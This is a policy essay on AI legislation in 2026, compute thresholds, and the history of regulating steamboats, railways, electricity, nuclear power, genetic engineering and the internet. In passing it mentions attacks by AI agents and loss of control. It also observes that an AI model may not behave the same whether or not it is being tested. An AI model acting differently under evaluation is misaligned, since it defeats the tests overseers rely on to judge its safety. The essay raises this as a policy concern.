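On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The main difference from the July FRONTIER Act is that the earlier bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency,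 audits and incident reports, while Jacobs called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". A single federal rule would spare companies duplicate paperwork. But nobody yet knows which reporting rules work, and different state laws are one way to find out.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require more than reporting. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress. The ban on release would apply to developers that refused to take part, so the bill is mostly a process rule with a severe penalty for refusing.

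The two senators wrote their bill before the incidents of 2026 and cited them a year later, when they pressed for a vote. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) quoted their letter as saying that the attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, still warned against smothering American innovation, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The new evidence strengthened the case but did not persuade the people who controlled the schedule, so a lack of proof cannot be the only obstacle. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

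| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers assess and reduce systemic risks | In force, with fines available since August |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with faster reporting | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Government gets early access to leading models | In operation; nominally voluntary |
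| FRONTIER Act | Audits, outside assessment and emergency orders | Introduced in July; revised text still to come |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power | Outline only |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory testing before release | Not passed |

The American measures are all based on specific dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and none is based on the claim that AI may change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Only the European definition covers that broader claim.

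### What a compute threshold measures

Most of these laws and bills use training compute to decide which models to cover. For a standard language model, developers can estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes

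6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That amount of training compute is nearly five times the European threshold and about half of California's, which is 10²⁶ operations. The model's developer would therefore have extra duties under EU law but none for this model under California's SB 53. Small changes in the model's design can alter the result.

| Version of the model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
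|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Trained on 4.2 × 10¹³ tokens | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| With a further 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Using only a tenth of its parameters for each token | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The last version is plausible, since many leading models activate only some of their parameters at a time. Such a model may be less capable than the original, but probably not ten times less capable.

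Compute is a useful trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, an official can check the figure against chips and electricity bills, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Casper and colleagues defend it as perhaps the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well. They add that when a law only requires registration, a mistake just means some company does unnecessary paperwork. Under a ban, the same mistake could keep a harmless product off the market, so a crude threshold is much easier to defend in SB 53 than in a law that required approval.

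Compute also becomes a worse proxy over time. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. An ability that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 6 × 10²⁵ next year, below California's threshold, and would fall below Europe's after four years. The July FRONTIER Act would have let officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ but not lower it. This would have protected small companies from an expanding regulator, but it would have prevented officials from adjusting the threshold to keep covering a dangerous ability as the compute it required fell. The California report recommended that lawmakers be able to replace the measure itself as well as the threshold.

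Compute is an even worse guide to transformative potential. Under Karnofsky's definition, a system can be transformative by speeding up a few sciences, and specialised scientific models can do this with very little computing power. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has changed how biologists work, was trained with far less than a thousandth of the computing power specified in the European threshold.

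A training threshold also does not measure how much people use a model. Running the example model takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so customers who generate 10¹⁴ tokens in a year use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the developer used to train it. If the model replaces clerks, it does so through that use, so a model of the same size that stays in a laboratory replaces nobody, although it could still help its developer build a successor.

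Training compute is a reasonable first filter for deciding which models to test for dangers that appear during development, such as loss of control, because a count of users would come too late. For effects on work, lawmakers would do better to base duties on how widely a model is used. The California report mentions the number of users as a possible threshold, and the European Commission can already take it into account. Officials could see where agents were taking over clerks' work sooner from usage figures than from productivity statistics, though only after employers had begun to rely on the agents.

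## How steamboats, railways and electricity came to be regulated

Steamboats, railways and electricity changed society enormously, and governments eventually regulated all three. In the United States this usually took decades. Some people conclude that lawmakers can wait until AI causes a definite problem, while others point to the people who died during the delay. The history also shows whether lawmakers justified regulation by citing deaths, monopoly or the prospect of a changed society.

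### Steamboats and the Franklin Institute

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat followed in 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. New York first encouraged steamboats by giving Fulton and his backer a monopoly on the state's waters. In 1824, the Supreme Court ended the monopoly and confirmed Congress's power to regulate navigation between states.

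Early proposals for preventing steamboat explosions varied in quality. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers and fitting each with two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored this good advice. After an explosion in New York Harbor in 1824, the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines, which boats on the western rivers depended on. But Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that low-pressure boilers had caused more explosion injuries than high-pressure ones up to 1832. The ban would have crippled western transport and left low-pressure boilers as dangerous as before.

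In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor blew up at Memphis, killing perhaps sixty people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the practical sciences, to find out why boilers exploded. The planned experiments cost about $1,500 and were the first private research the federal government funded.

The Institute's researchers built a small glass boiler to watch the water, and blew up larger boilers in a quarry. They burst one by raising the pressure slowly, which disproved steamboat men's belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. They also disproved a theory that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the hydrogen then exploded. Adding water to very hot steam lowered the pressure in the experiments, contrary to a theory that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler. The Institute's reports of 1836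 and 1837 recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties.

Congress was not interested in regulating steamboats. "Let the Government attend to its own business," one member said. The House changed its mind only after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 120 people.

### The weak act of 1838 and the strong act of 1852

The act of 1838 required inspections of steamboat boilers every six months but did not say what inspectors should check. An inspector's only pay for the job was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. Some inspectors issued certificates without going on board. The act also treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages.

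In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported 272 known steamboat accidents and 1,921 deaths in the United States. Opponents of regulation had argued that owners would protect passengers out of self-interest. The committee replied that insurance reduced the owners' risk without reducing the passengers', and that engineers got used to danger. This was a good answer, but the committee's account of explosions still included the theory that hot steam could instantly turn spray into more steam. The Franklin Institute had disproved that theory years earlier, but only 500 separate copies of its report existed, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

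In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a stronger act, whose title gives its purpose as the "better Security of the lives of Passengers". It required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with cold water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. A boiler meant to work at 100 pounds per square inch had to withstand 150. Cold water stores little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test rather than explode.

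Inspectors now received government salaries and could license engineers and pilots. Nine supervising inspectors met every year to agree on common rules (Short, 1922, *Steamboat-Inspection Service*). Congress set the main requirements and left much of the detail to people who understood boilers.

### Whether the steamboat laws worked

John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the best-known history of the episode, argues that public anger and the efforts of scientifically informed people slowly overcame the belief that owners' self-interest was enough to keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues accept that the act of 1852 helped, but dispute that safety had been getting worse before it. The totals below are calculated from their figures for boiler explosions and travel on the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

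| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1834–38 | 53 | 634 | 23 | 273 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1856–60 | 25 | 402 | 2 | 29 |

Between the first period and the third, explosions per mile fell by almost 80%, mostly because builders and engineers learned from experience. But travel grew nineteenfold, so the number of explosions quadrupled. Someone reading the newspapers in 1850 would have thought that steamboats were getting more dangerous, even though the risk of a journey had fallen. A government has reason to care about both the total number of deaths and the risk per mile.

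Langlois and colleagues found no detectable effect of the 1838 act. After the 1852 act, explosions per mile were on average 63% below the earlier trend, although the gap had shrunk to 42% by 1860. Some of the difference may be due to better equipment, including pumps that kept boilers full while a boat was docked. The paper also suggests that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. This seems doubtful for the years before 1849, because the government did not print 10,000 copies of a report summarising the Institute's work until that year.

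Other accounts are less careful. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) credits the two acts together with a dramatic fall in explosions. A supporter's letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* said that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the first seven months of 1853, against more than 500 in the same months of 1852. But explosions on the western rivers killed 114 people in 1854, so the seven-month record was weak evidence of the law's effect. The death tolls are also uncertain. *Steamboat Act of 1852* says that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act, whereas Langlois and colleagues' figures imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in the whole of 1852.

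In the longer run, steamboat travel became much safer. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) reports that deaths fell over thirty years from one in about 55,000 people carried to one in 1.7 million. The inspectors, who were not neutral, wrote in 1862 that most owners had come to accept the law.

The inspection service also made a serious mistake when the Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard, a device meant to warn engineers when a boiler got too hot. Hundreds of boats had one by 1855. Bernhardt (2008) found in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* that the guard apparently worked badly and that engineers called it a "humbug". Their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. The pressure test was a better rule because it checked whether a boiler was strong enough and left builders to decide how to make it so.

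### Railways

American railways began carrying paying passengers in 1830. For decades the government mostly encouraged them, eventually giving them more than 100 million acres of land. By the 1870s many midwestern farmers depended on a single railway to get their grain to market and complained that it charged whatever it liked. Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed laws to control railway rates between 1871 and 1874.

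The Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate the price of journeys that crossed their borders. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required "reasonable and just" rates and set up a federal commission. The act also limited when railways could charge more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line. A railway might, for example, charge a farmer $30 to send a load 100 miles, but charge a city merchant with a choice of railways only $20 to send the same load 300 miles.

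The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that many railway managers had welcomed federal regulation because it could protect them from price wars. Farmers and merchants had campaigned for it too, so the law cannot have been only the railways' idea. The courts soon left the commission with little power over rates, so Congress strengthened it in 1906.

Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, compares railways with cloud computing, the rented computing power that many AI companies depend on. By his figures, railway companies controlled 90% of the coal market around 1900, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market. He suggests similar remedies, such as banning cloud companies from favouring the AI firms they have invested in. His chronology is loose, because the first state laws on railway rates came a generation before 1900, but the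 comparison is useful because it requires only evidence of market power and unfair treatment, not a forecast of how AI will change society.

Safety laws took even longer. Brakemen joined railway cars by standing between them and guiding a pin through a metal link, and many were crushed. Eli Janney patented a practical automatic coupler in 1873, and George Westinghouse had patented an air brake in 1869. Congress did not require automatic couplers and power brakes until the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, and the railways had until 1900 to comply fully.

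Coupling accidents killed more than 400 railway workers and injured about 11,000 in 1893. In 1902 they killed fewer than 200 and injured about 3,000, even though the railways employed about a third more people. Overall safety improved less, because the law did not address many of the other ways trains killed people. About one railway worker in 320 died on the job in 1893, and about one in 400 in 1902.

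Britain acted much sooner, passing the Railway Regulation Act in 1840, 15 years after the first public steam railway opened. The act required companies to report accidents that injured people, and it let government inspectors examine new lines. An act of 1844 gave the government an option to buy future railways after 21 years, or to revise their charges if profits were very high. Parliament was worried about monopolies that had not yet fully formed, and it kept the power to deal with them later. The government never used the option, so it is hard to say whether the threat restrained the railway companies.

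### Britain's limits on road vehicles

The Locomotive Act of 1865 is the standard example of a rule that came too early. It limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required somebody to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament was worried about frightened horses, damaged roads and danger to other travellers. When Karl Benz patented the motor car two decades later, the Act's wording covered cars as well, though Parliament had not intended to suppress them.

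The law made it difficult to use or sell a car in Britain until Parliament exempted light vehicles from the worst restrictions in 1896. British car making began in earnest at about that time, when French and German firms already had several years' experience. It is less clear how much lasting damage the law did. Britain still made fewer cars than France in 1913, which suggests that other causes mattered too, such as how British firms organised production. American manufacturers also started later than the French, although they faced no national law of this kind.

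The act could have delayed petrol cars by ten years at most, from Benz's patent in 1886 to 1896. It may have affected steam vehicles more, but high road tolls and competition from railways had already hurt them in the 1830s. The evidence supports a temporary delay. More generally, a rule written for one machine can restrict a better one that lawmakers did not foresee.

### Electricity

Insurers acted on electrical safety before legislators did because they had to pay for the fires that faulty wiring started. New York's fire insurers issued wiring rules in 1881, a year before Thomas Edison's company opened its first central power station in the city. Insurers and engineers agreed on a national code in 1897, and many cities later wrote it into law. Insurers could improve safety without waiting for Congress because they could learn from hundreds of small fires and refuse to cover badly wired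 buildings.

Many cities at first allowed several electricity companies to compete, but running two sets of wires down the same street was wasteful, and the companies tended to merge. Massachusetts put electricity companies under a state board in 1887. Wisconsin and New York set up broader utility commissions in 1907, and most other states copied them. States usually protected a company from competitors in exchange for control over its prices.

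Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, had asked for such a bargain in 1898. Economists still disagree about who benefited:

- George Stigler and Claire Friedland (1962) compared states with and without commissions and found no significant effect on prices.
- Gregg Jarrell (1978) found that the states that adopted commissions early had relatively low prices and profits beforehand, and that both rose afterwards. This suggests that the commissions protected companies from competition.
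- William Hausman and John Neufeld (2002) argued that companies wanted regulation because secure local monopolies could borrow money more cheaply.

If the last explanation is right, customers may have benefited too, since cheaper borrowing pays for more power stations.

Britain again regulated much sooner, passing the Electric Lighting Act in 1882, only a year after the country's first public electricity supply began. The Act provided for safety rules and let local authorities buy out private electricity companies after 21 years. Parliament had seen gas companies become local monopolies and expected the same of electricity. Investors thought the buyout terms very poor and complained that they would lose their businesses just as these became profitable. In 1888 Parliament doubled the period to 42 years. Britain was slow to adopt electricity, partly because of the Act and partly because gas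 was cheap.

### The grounds lawmakers gave

| Technology | First commercial use | First general safety or rate law | Lag in years | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, US | 1807 | 1838, federal safety | 31 | Passengers' deaths |
| Railways, Britain | 1825 | 1840, safety | 15 | Public safety |
| Railways, US | 1830 | 1871, state rates | 41 | Unfair charges by monopolies |
| Railways, US | 1830 | 1893, federal safety | 63 | Deaths and injuries of workers and travellers |
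| Steam road vehicles, Britain | 1831 | 1861, weight and speed | 30 | Damage to roads and danger to other traffic |
| Electricity, Britain | 1881 | 1882, supply and safety | 1 | Safety and expected monopoly |
| Electricity, US | 1882 | 1907, state commissions | 25 | Monopoly |

Some of these dates are debatable. Several American states passed steamboat laws before 1838, for example, and many early railway charters limited fares. Britain passed a milder road vehicle law in 1861, before the 1865 act.

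None of the laws in the table restricted a technology on the ground that it would transform society. When governments responded to that prospect, they usually offered help, such as granting Fulton a monopoly and giving land to the railways.

But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because lawmakers did not always wait for proof of harm. Britain's laws on electricity and future railways addressed monopolies that Parliament only expected, based on a specific danger it recognised from an older industry. The American rate laws were also closer to an argument from social change than the word "monopoly" suggests. Farmers objected to high charges because railways had already transformed farming and left them dependent on one company. Lawmakers were responding to that transformation and to who gained from it.

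Deaths did not always lead to regulation either. Peter Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) concerns boilers on land, which killed many people without leading to regular state inspection. Steamboat explosions were more spectacular and killed passengers from every class, whereas factory boilers mostly killed workers. On American railways in 1900, worker deaths outnumbered passenger deaths ten to one, yet the first federal safety law for railways came 55 years after the first for steamboats. Governments' reasons for acting therefore reflect who had political influence, and are a poor guide to which reasons were good.

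Nineteenth-century governments regulated much less in general, and none of these technologies threatened to kill everyone. So the fact that nobody regulated electricity because of its potential is weak evidence about whether AI's potential is a good reason to regulate it.

### Whether the delay was worth it

Delaying regulation was useful while people were still learning about these technologies. A law passed in 1824 could have banned high-pressure steamboat engines. A law requiring automatic couplers in 1875 could have required the wrong design, since inventors patented thousands of couplers and the railways' engineers didn't agree on a standard type until 1887.

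Delay was much harder to justify once people knew a good remedy. Boiler explosions on the western rivers killed about 1,560 people from 1839 to 1852, while the weak steamboat act was in force. If the stronger act had applied throughout, and had reduced deaths by the same 63% as explosions, it would have saved about

0.63 × 1,560 ≈ 980 lives.

The true number is probably lower, because some of the best safety equipment became practical only around 1850. But boilers could already be pressure-tested, and the Philadelphia panel had recommended testing them in 1817. If an earlier law on railway couplers would have prevented some 250 deaths a year, the six years between the agreed standard and the act of 1893 may have led to about 1,500 deaths.

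Regulating early could also do harm, and the mistakes took years to correct. Parliament took six years to improve the buyout terms for electricity companies and 31 to exempt light vehicles from the Locomotive Act. Early laws that gathered information, such as Britain's requirement that railways report accidents, did the least harm. The Franklin Institute's experiments cost even less, and Congress could have paid for them a decade earlier.

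### If AI spreads or improves faster

Travel on the western steamboats grew by about 14% a year between the late 1820s and 1850. At that rate, travel would increase by almost half if Congress took three years to pass a law. If the use of an AI system doubled every year, it would be eight times as great after three years. Even if the risk per use halved over that period, the yearly harm would be four times as great. Legislators who waited as long as their predecessors would therefore allow far more harm, unless AI became safer much faster than steamboats did.

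The comparison is more reassuring if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, because insurers would have time to develop safety standards from many small accidents, as they did for wiring. Even then, the history of steamboats and railway couplers suggests preparing to act as soon as a remedy is known, because Congress was often slow to use what people had learned.

AI's faster improvement also makes it harder to write specific rules that last. By the end of the 1830s the western steamboat engine had reached its mature form, and later changes mostly made it more powerful. In the act of 1852, Congress could therefore specify a pressure for a boiler 42 inches across, made of iron a quarter of an inch thick, and expect the figure to stay useful for years. AI's design is less settled, so a rule that specific might be obsolete before inspectors had learned to apply it. Inspectors could also trust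 the pressure test because a boiler behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which is not always true of an AI model.

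## How nuclear energy, genetic engineering and the internet were regulated

The first laws on steamboats, railways and electricity dealt with deaths, damage or monopolies. In 1946, by contrast, Congress legislated for a civilian nuclear industry that did not yet exist, and said in the law that it expected the industry to change society. In the 1970s, biologists stopped some of their own genetic engineering experiments before anyone had been hurt. In the 1990s, American officials expected the internet to transform commerce, and concluded that governments should mostly leave it alone.

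### Atomic energy

The U.S. Congress opened the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* by admitting that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect "the social, economic, and political structures of today". Congress expected "profound changes in our present way of life" and warned that it would have to revise the law. The Act came closer than any of the nineteenth-century laws to regulating a technology because of its potential to transform society.

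Under the Act, the government owned all fissionable material (the enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs) and every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon. Anyone who passed on secret data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. Before licensing a civilian use, the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. Congress then had 90 days to forbid the use. This gave elected politicians a chance to refuse a technology in advance, which is roughly what supporters of democratic consent want for AI. But Congress replaced the law before the procedure had been tested on any commercial power station.

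The main reason for the controls was the bomb. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the 1946 Act emphasised weapons and secrecy and acknowledged peaceful uses only in passing. Later events support this reading. Politicians still hoped that atomic energy would transform life when the U.S. Congress let private companies build and run reactors in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. But they had come to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first, and one AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". Politicians expected great change both when they created a state monopoly in 1946 and when they tried to speed up the industry eight years later.

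The 1954 Act required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure it could run there safely. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the report, and its commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. The companies still needed a second licence to operate the reactor, but refusing it would have meant wasting a finished plant. Some of the fuel melted in 1966, three years after the reactor started up, though nobody was hurt. Congress separated promotion from regulation in 1974. A government that wants to win a race in AI while regulating its developers would face the same conflict.

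### The liability cap of 1957

Companies did not want to run nuclear reactors with only the insurance they could buy privately, which was at most $60 million per reactor. In March 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a worst-case accident would cause 3,000 deaths and $7 billion in damage, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That year's Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million. In the worst case, victims would have been compensated for 8% of the damage unless Congress approved more money.

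The U.S. Code still says that the Price-Anderson Act, which capped nuclear companies' liability for accidents, was meant to protect the public and encourage "the development of the atomic energy industry". Walker and Wellock think the motive was largely to promote the industry. The Act did help victims, who could count on money that a bankrupt company might not have had. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. But the cap gave companies no financial reason to prevent damage above it, just as a company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

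Senator Clinton Anderson used the companies' need for insurance to get safety reforms. His amendments to the insurance bill made the experts' reports public and required hearings on reactor applications, and the AEC accepted them to avoid endangering the bill. Congress originally passed the insurance scheme for ten years. It has since extended the scheme five times (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and the scheme now expires at the end of 2065, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

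### What regulation added to the cost of reactors

People who oppose regulating AI often cite nuclear power as a warning. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Most technologies instead get cheaper with experience. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and administration accounted for 72% of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987.

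It is much harder to say how much of this was due to regulation. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to new rules. It also reports that Eash-Gates and colleagues found that regulation caused at least 30% of the rise from 1976 to 1988.

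Their figure covers only the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. That building's direct costs were 3–4% of the plant's total. The figure also counts only direct interference with construction by safety rules and inspectors. Safety goals influenced redesigns too, so regulation's full share of the rise in that building's cost may have been above 30%. Nobody can work out regulation's share for a whole plant from this figure.

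The timing of nuclear rules added a lot to the cost of building plants. Regulators had issued 21 guides on acceptable design and construction by 1971 and 143 by 1978, and they often applied new requirements to half-built plants, so builders had to remove finished work. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke argues that policy choices drove up American costs, since several other countries avoided the increase. He considers changes during construction the largest cause, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Growing cost of U.S. nuclear construction is triggered by policy decisions* (2026). But some of the new rules dealt with real dangers, such as earthquakes, which designers had not considered until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault.

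Lawmakers who act on a technology's potential can misjudge that potential. Civilian nuclear power, for example, never brought the profound changes that Congress expected. In 1962 the AEC predicted that it might supply up to half of American generating capacity by 2000, but the actual share was about 12%. Regulation was probably one reason for the shortfall, along with cheap fossil fuels and slower growth in demand for electricity.

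### Lives lost to other fuels

Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so building fewer reactors probably led to more deaths. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from European power stations killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, and about 3 from gas. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Replacing it with coal would therefore kill about 200 people a year, and replacing it with gas about 24.

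Estimates for the whole world vary widely. Kharecha and Hansen calculated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, assuming that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would have replaced it. Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013) objected in *Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* that energy efficiency and renewables can cut emissions more effectively. Kharecha and Hansen answered in *Response to Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* that only another source of constant power can easily replace a coal plant. Their assumption that fossil fuels would have replaced nuclear power seems reasonable for most of the period, since wind and solar power were expensive until near its end.

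Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that the slowdown in reactor construction after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to the loss of 318 million years of life, though they warn against taking the number literally. If each death shortens a life by about ten years, that is some 32 million deaths, or more than 800,000 a year. Kharecha and Hansen's figure implies that all the reactors in the world prevented about 46,000 deaths a year. The two estimates use different methods and cover different periods, but it is hard to believe that the unbuilt reactors would have saved 18 times as many people as the existing ones did.

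Neither estimate measures the harm from regulation. Makarin and colleagues mainly blame fossil fuel interests that exploited public fear. The firmest evidence comes from Germany, which closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident of 2011. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, uses hourly power plant data to estimate that the phase-out cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier version of the study put those deaths at about 1,100 a year, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. However, closing working reactors is a different policy from regulating new ones.

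Winter and Bullock write that regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how many reactors regulation alone prevented. The German study does show that excessive caution can kill many people without a visible accident.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues spliced genes from one organism into bacteria, which then copied them. This technique, known as recombinant DNA, was not a general-purpose technology at the time. According to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), it had no practical application yet but could revolutionise molecular biology.

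In a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Boyer and Cohen, who invented the technique, also signed the letter. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

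The pause ended the following February, when about 150 people met for four days at Asilomar in California. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (1975) says their aim was to review the science and discuss how to deal with its potential hazards. They agreed to let most experiments go ahead, with stricter containment where the estimated risk was higher. Containment was both physical, with measures such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological, with bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, adopted guidelines on this model in June 1976, according to *Asilomar Conference*.

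The scientists had set their own agenda, which left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. People living near the laboratories had no say. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected and halted the riskier work there for about seven months, until a panel of residents approved it with extra safeguards.

### Why the NIH could loosen its rules

The NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and again several times in the early 1980s, by which time most experiments needed no special approval. Regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982. Several things made it possible to relax the rules so quickly:

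- The NIH could amend the guidelines itself. Congress had considered turning them into a statute in 1977 but never did.
- The rules had levels, so the NIH could move one type of experiment down a level without giving up on containment.
- Researchers could test some of the feared events directly. In one experiment, they put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself.
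- The scientists whom the rules burdened had a strong incentive to do such tests.

A clean safety record would have been much weaker evidence. If each experiment has a chance *q* of causing an accident, the chance that *n* experiments cause none is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls below 5% only when *q* is more than about 3/*n*. Ten thousand safe experiments would therefore not rule out an accident rate of 3 in 10,000, and containment might have been the reason there were no accidents. Deliberately exposing mice showed researchers what would happen if containment failed.

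AI regulators could copy the first two features fairly easily by setting duties in levels and letting an agency revise them. The third is harder to copy. The standard laboratory strain of bacteria hardly changed between 1975 and 1980, so old results still applied, but regulators may learn little about a more capable AI model from a safety test of its predecessor. The NIH could also withhold grants from scientists who broke the rules. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a regulator would need legal powers instead.

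### Restraint on the internet

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel, partly because it screened what users posted. The ruling gave services a reason not to screen anything. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post and lets them remove objectionable material. Congress wrote that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". But the same legislation made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down that part in 1997.

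The Clinton administration argued in its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997) that the private sector should lead, governments should avoid undue restrictions, and any necessary laws should be simple and predictable. Officials thought that the internet could revolutionise commerce, that rules written for telephones and broadcasting might not fit it, and that technology would soon make detailed new rules obsolete. The internet's potential to change society was therefore part of the case for limiting regulation.

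On privacy, the administration preferred to let the industry regulate itself but promised to reconsider if this failed. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed websites that collected personal information and found that only a fifth were at least partly following all four basic principles of fair practice. It asked Congress to legislate, but Congress did not pass a general privacy law. The promise was similar to an if-then commitment, except that nobody had defined failure or was required to act when it occurred.

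### Encryption and home taping

The government regulated encryption much more strictly, treating it as a munition because criminals and foreign states could use it to hide their messages. American companies could generally export only weak versions with 40-bit keys, of which there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 a graduate student used about 250 university computers to find the right key in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key, which was already available inside the United States, has 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities.

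Officials also proposed giving the government a way into encrypted messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping, as Kapoor and Narayanan recounted in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But the export rules did lasting damage. In 2015, fifteen years after the main restrictions ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

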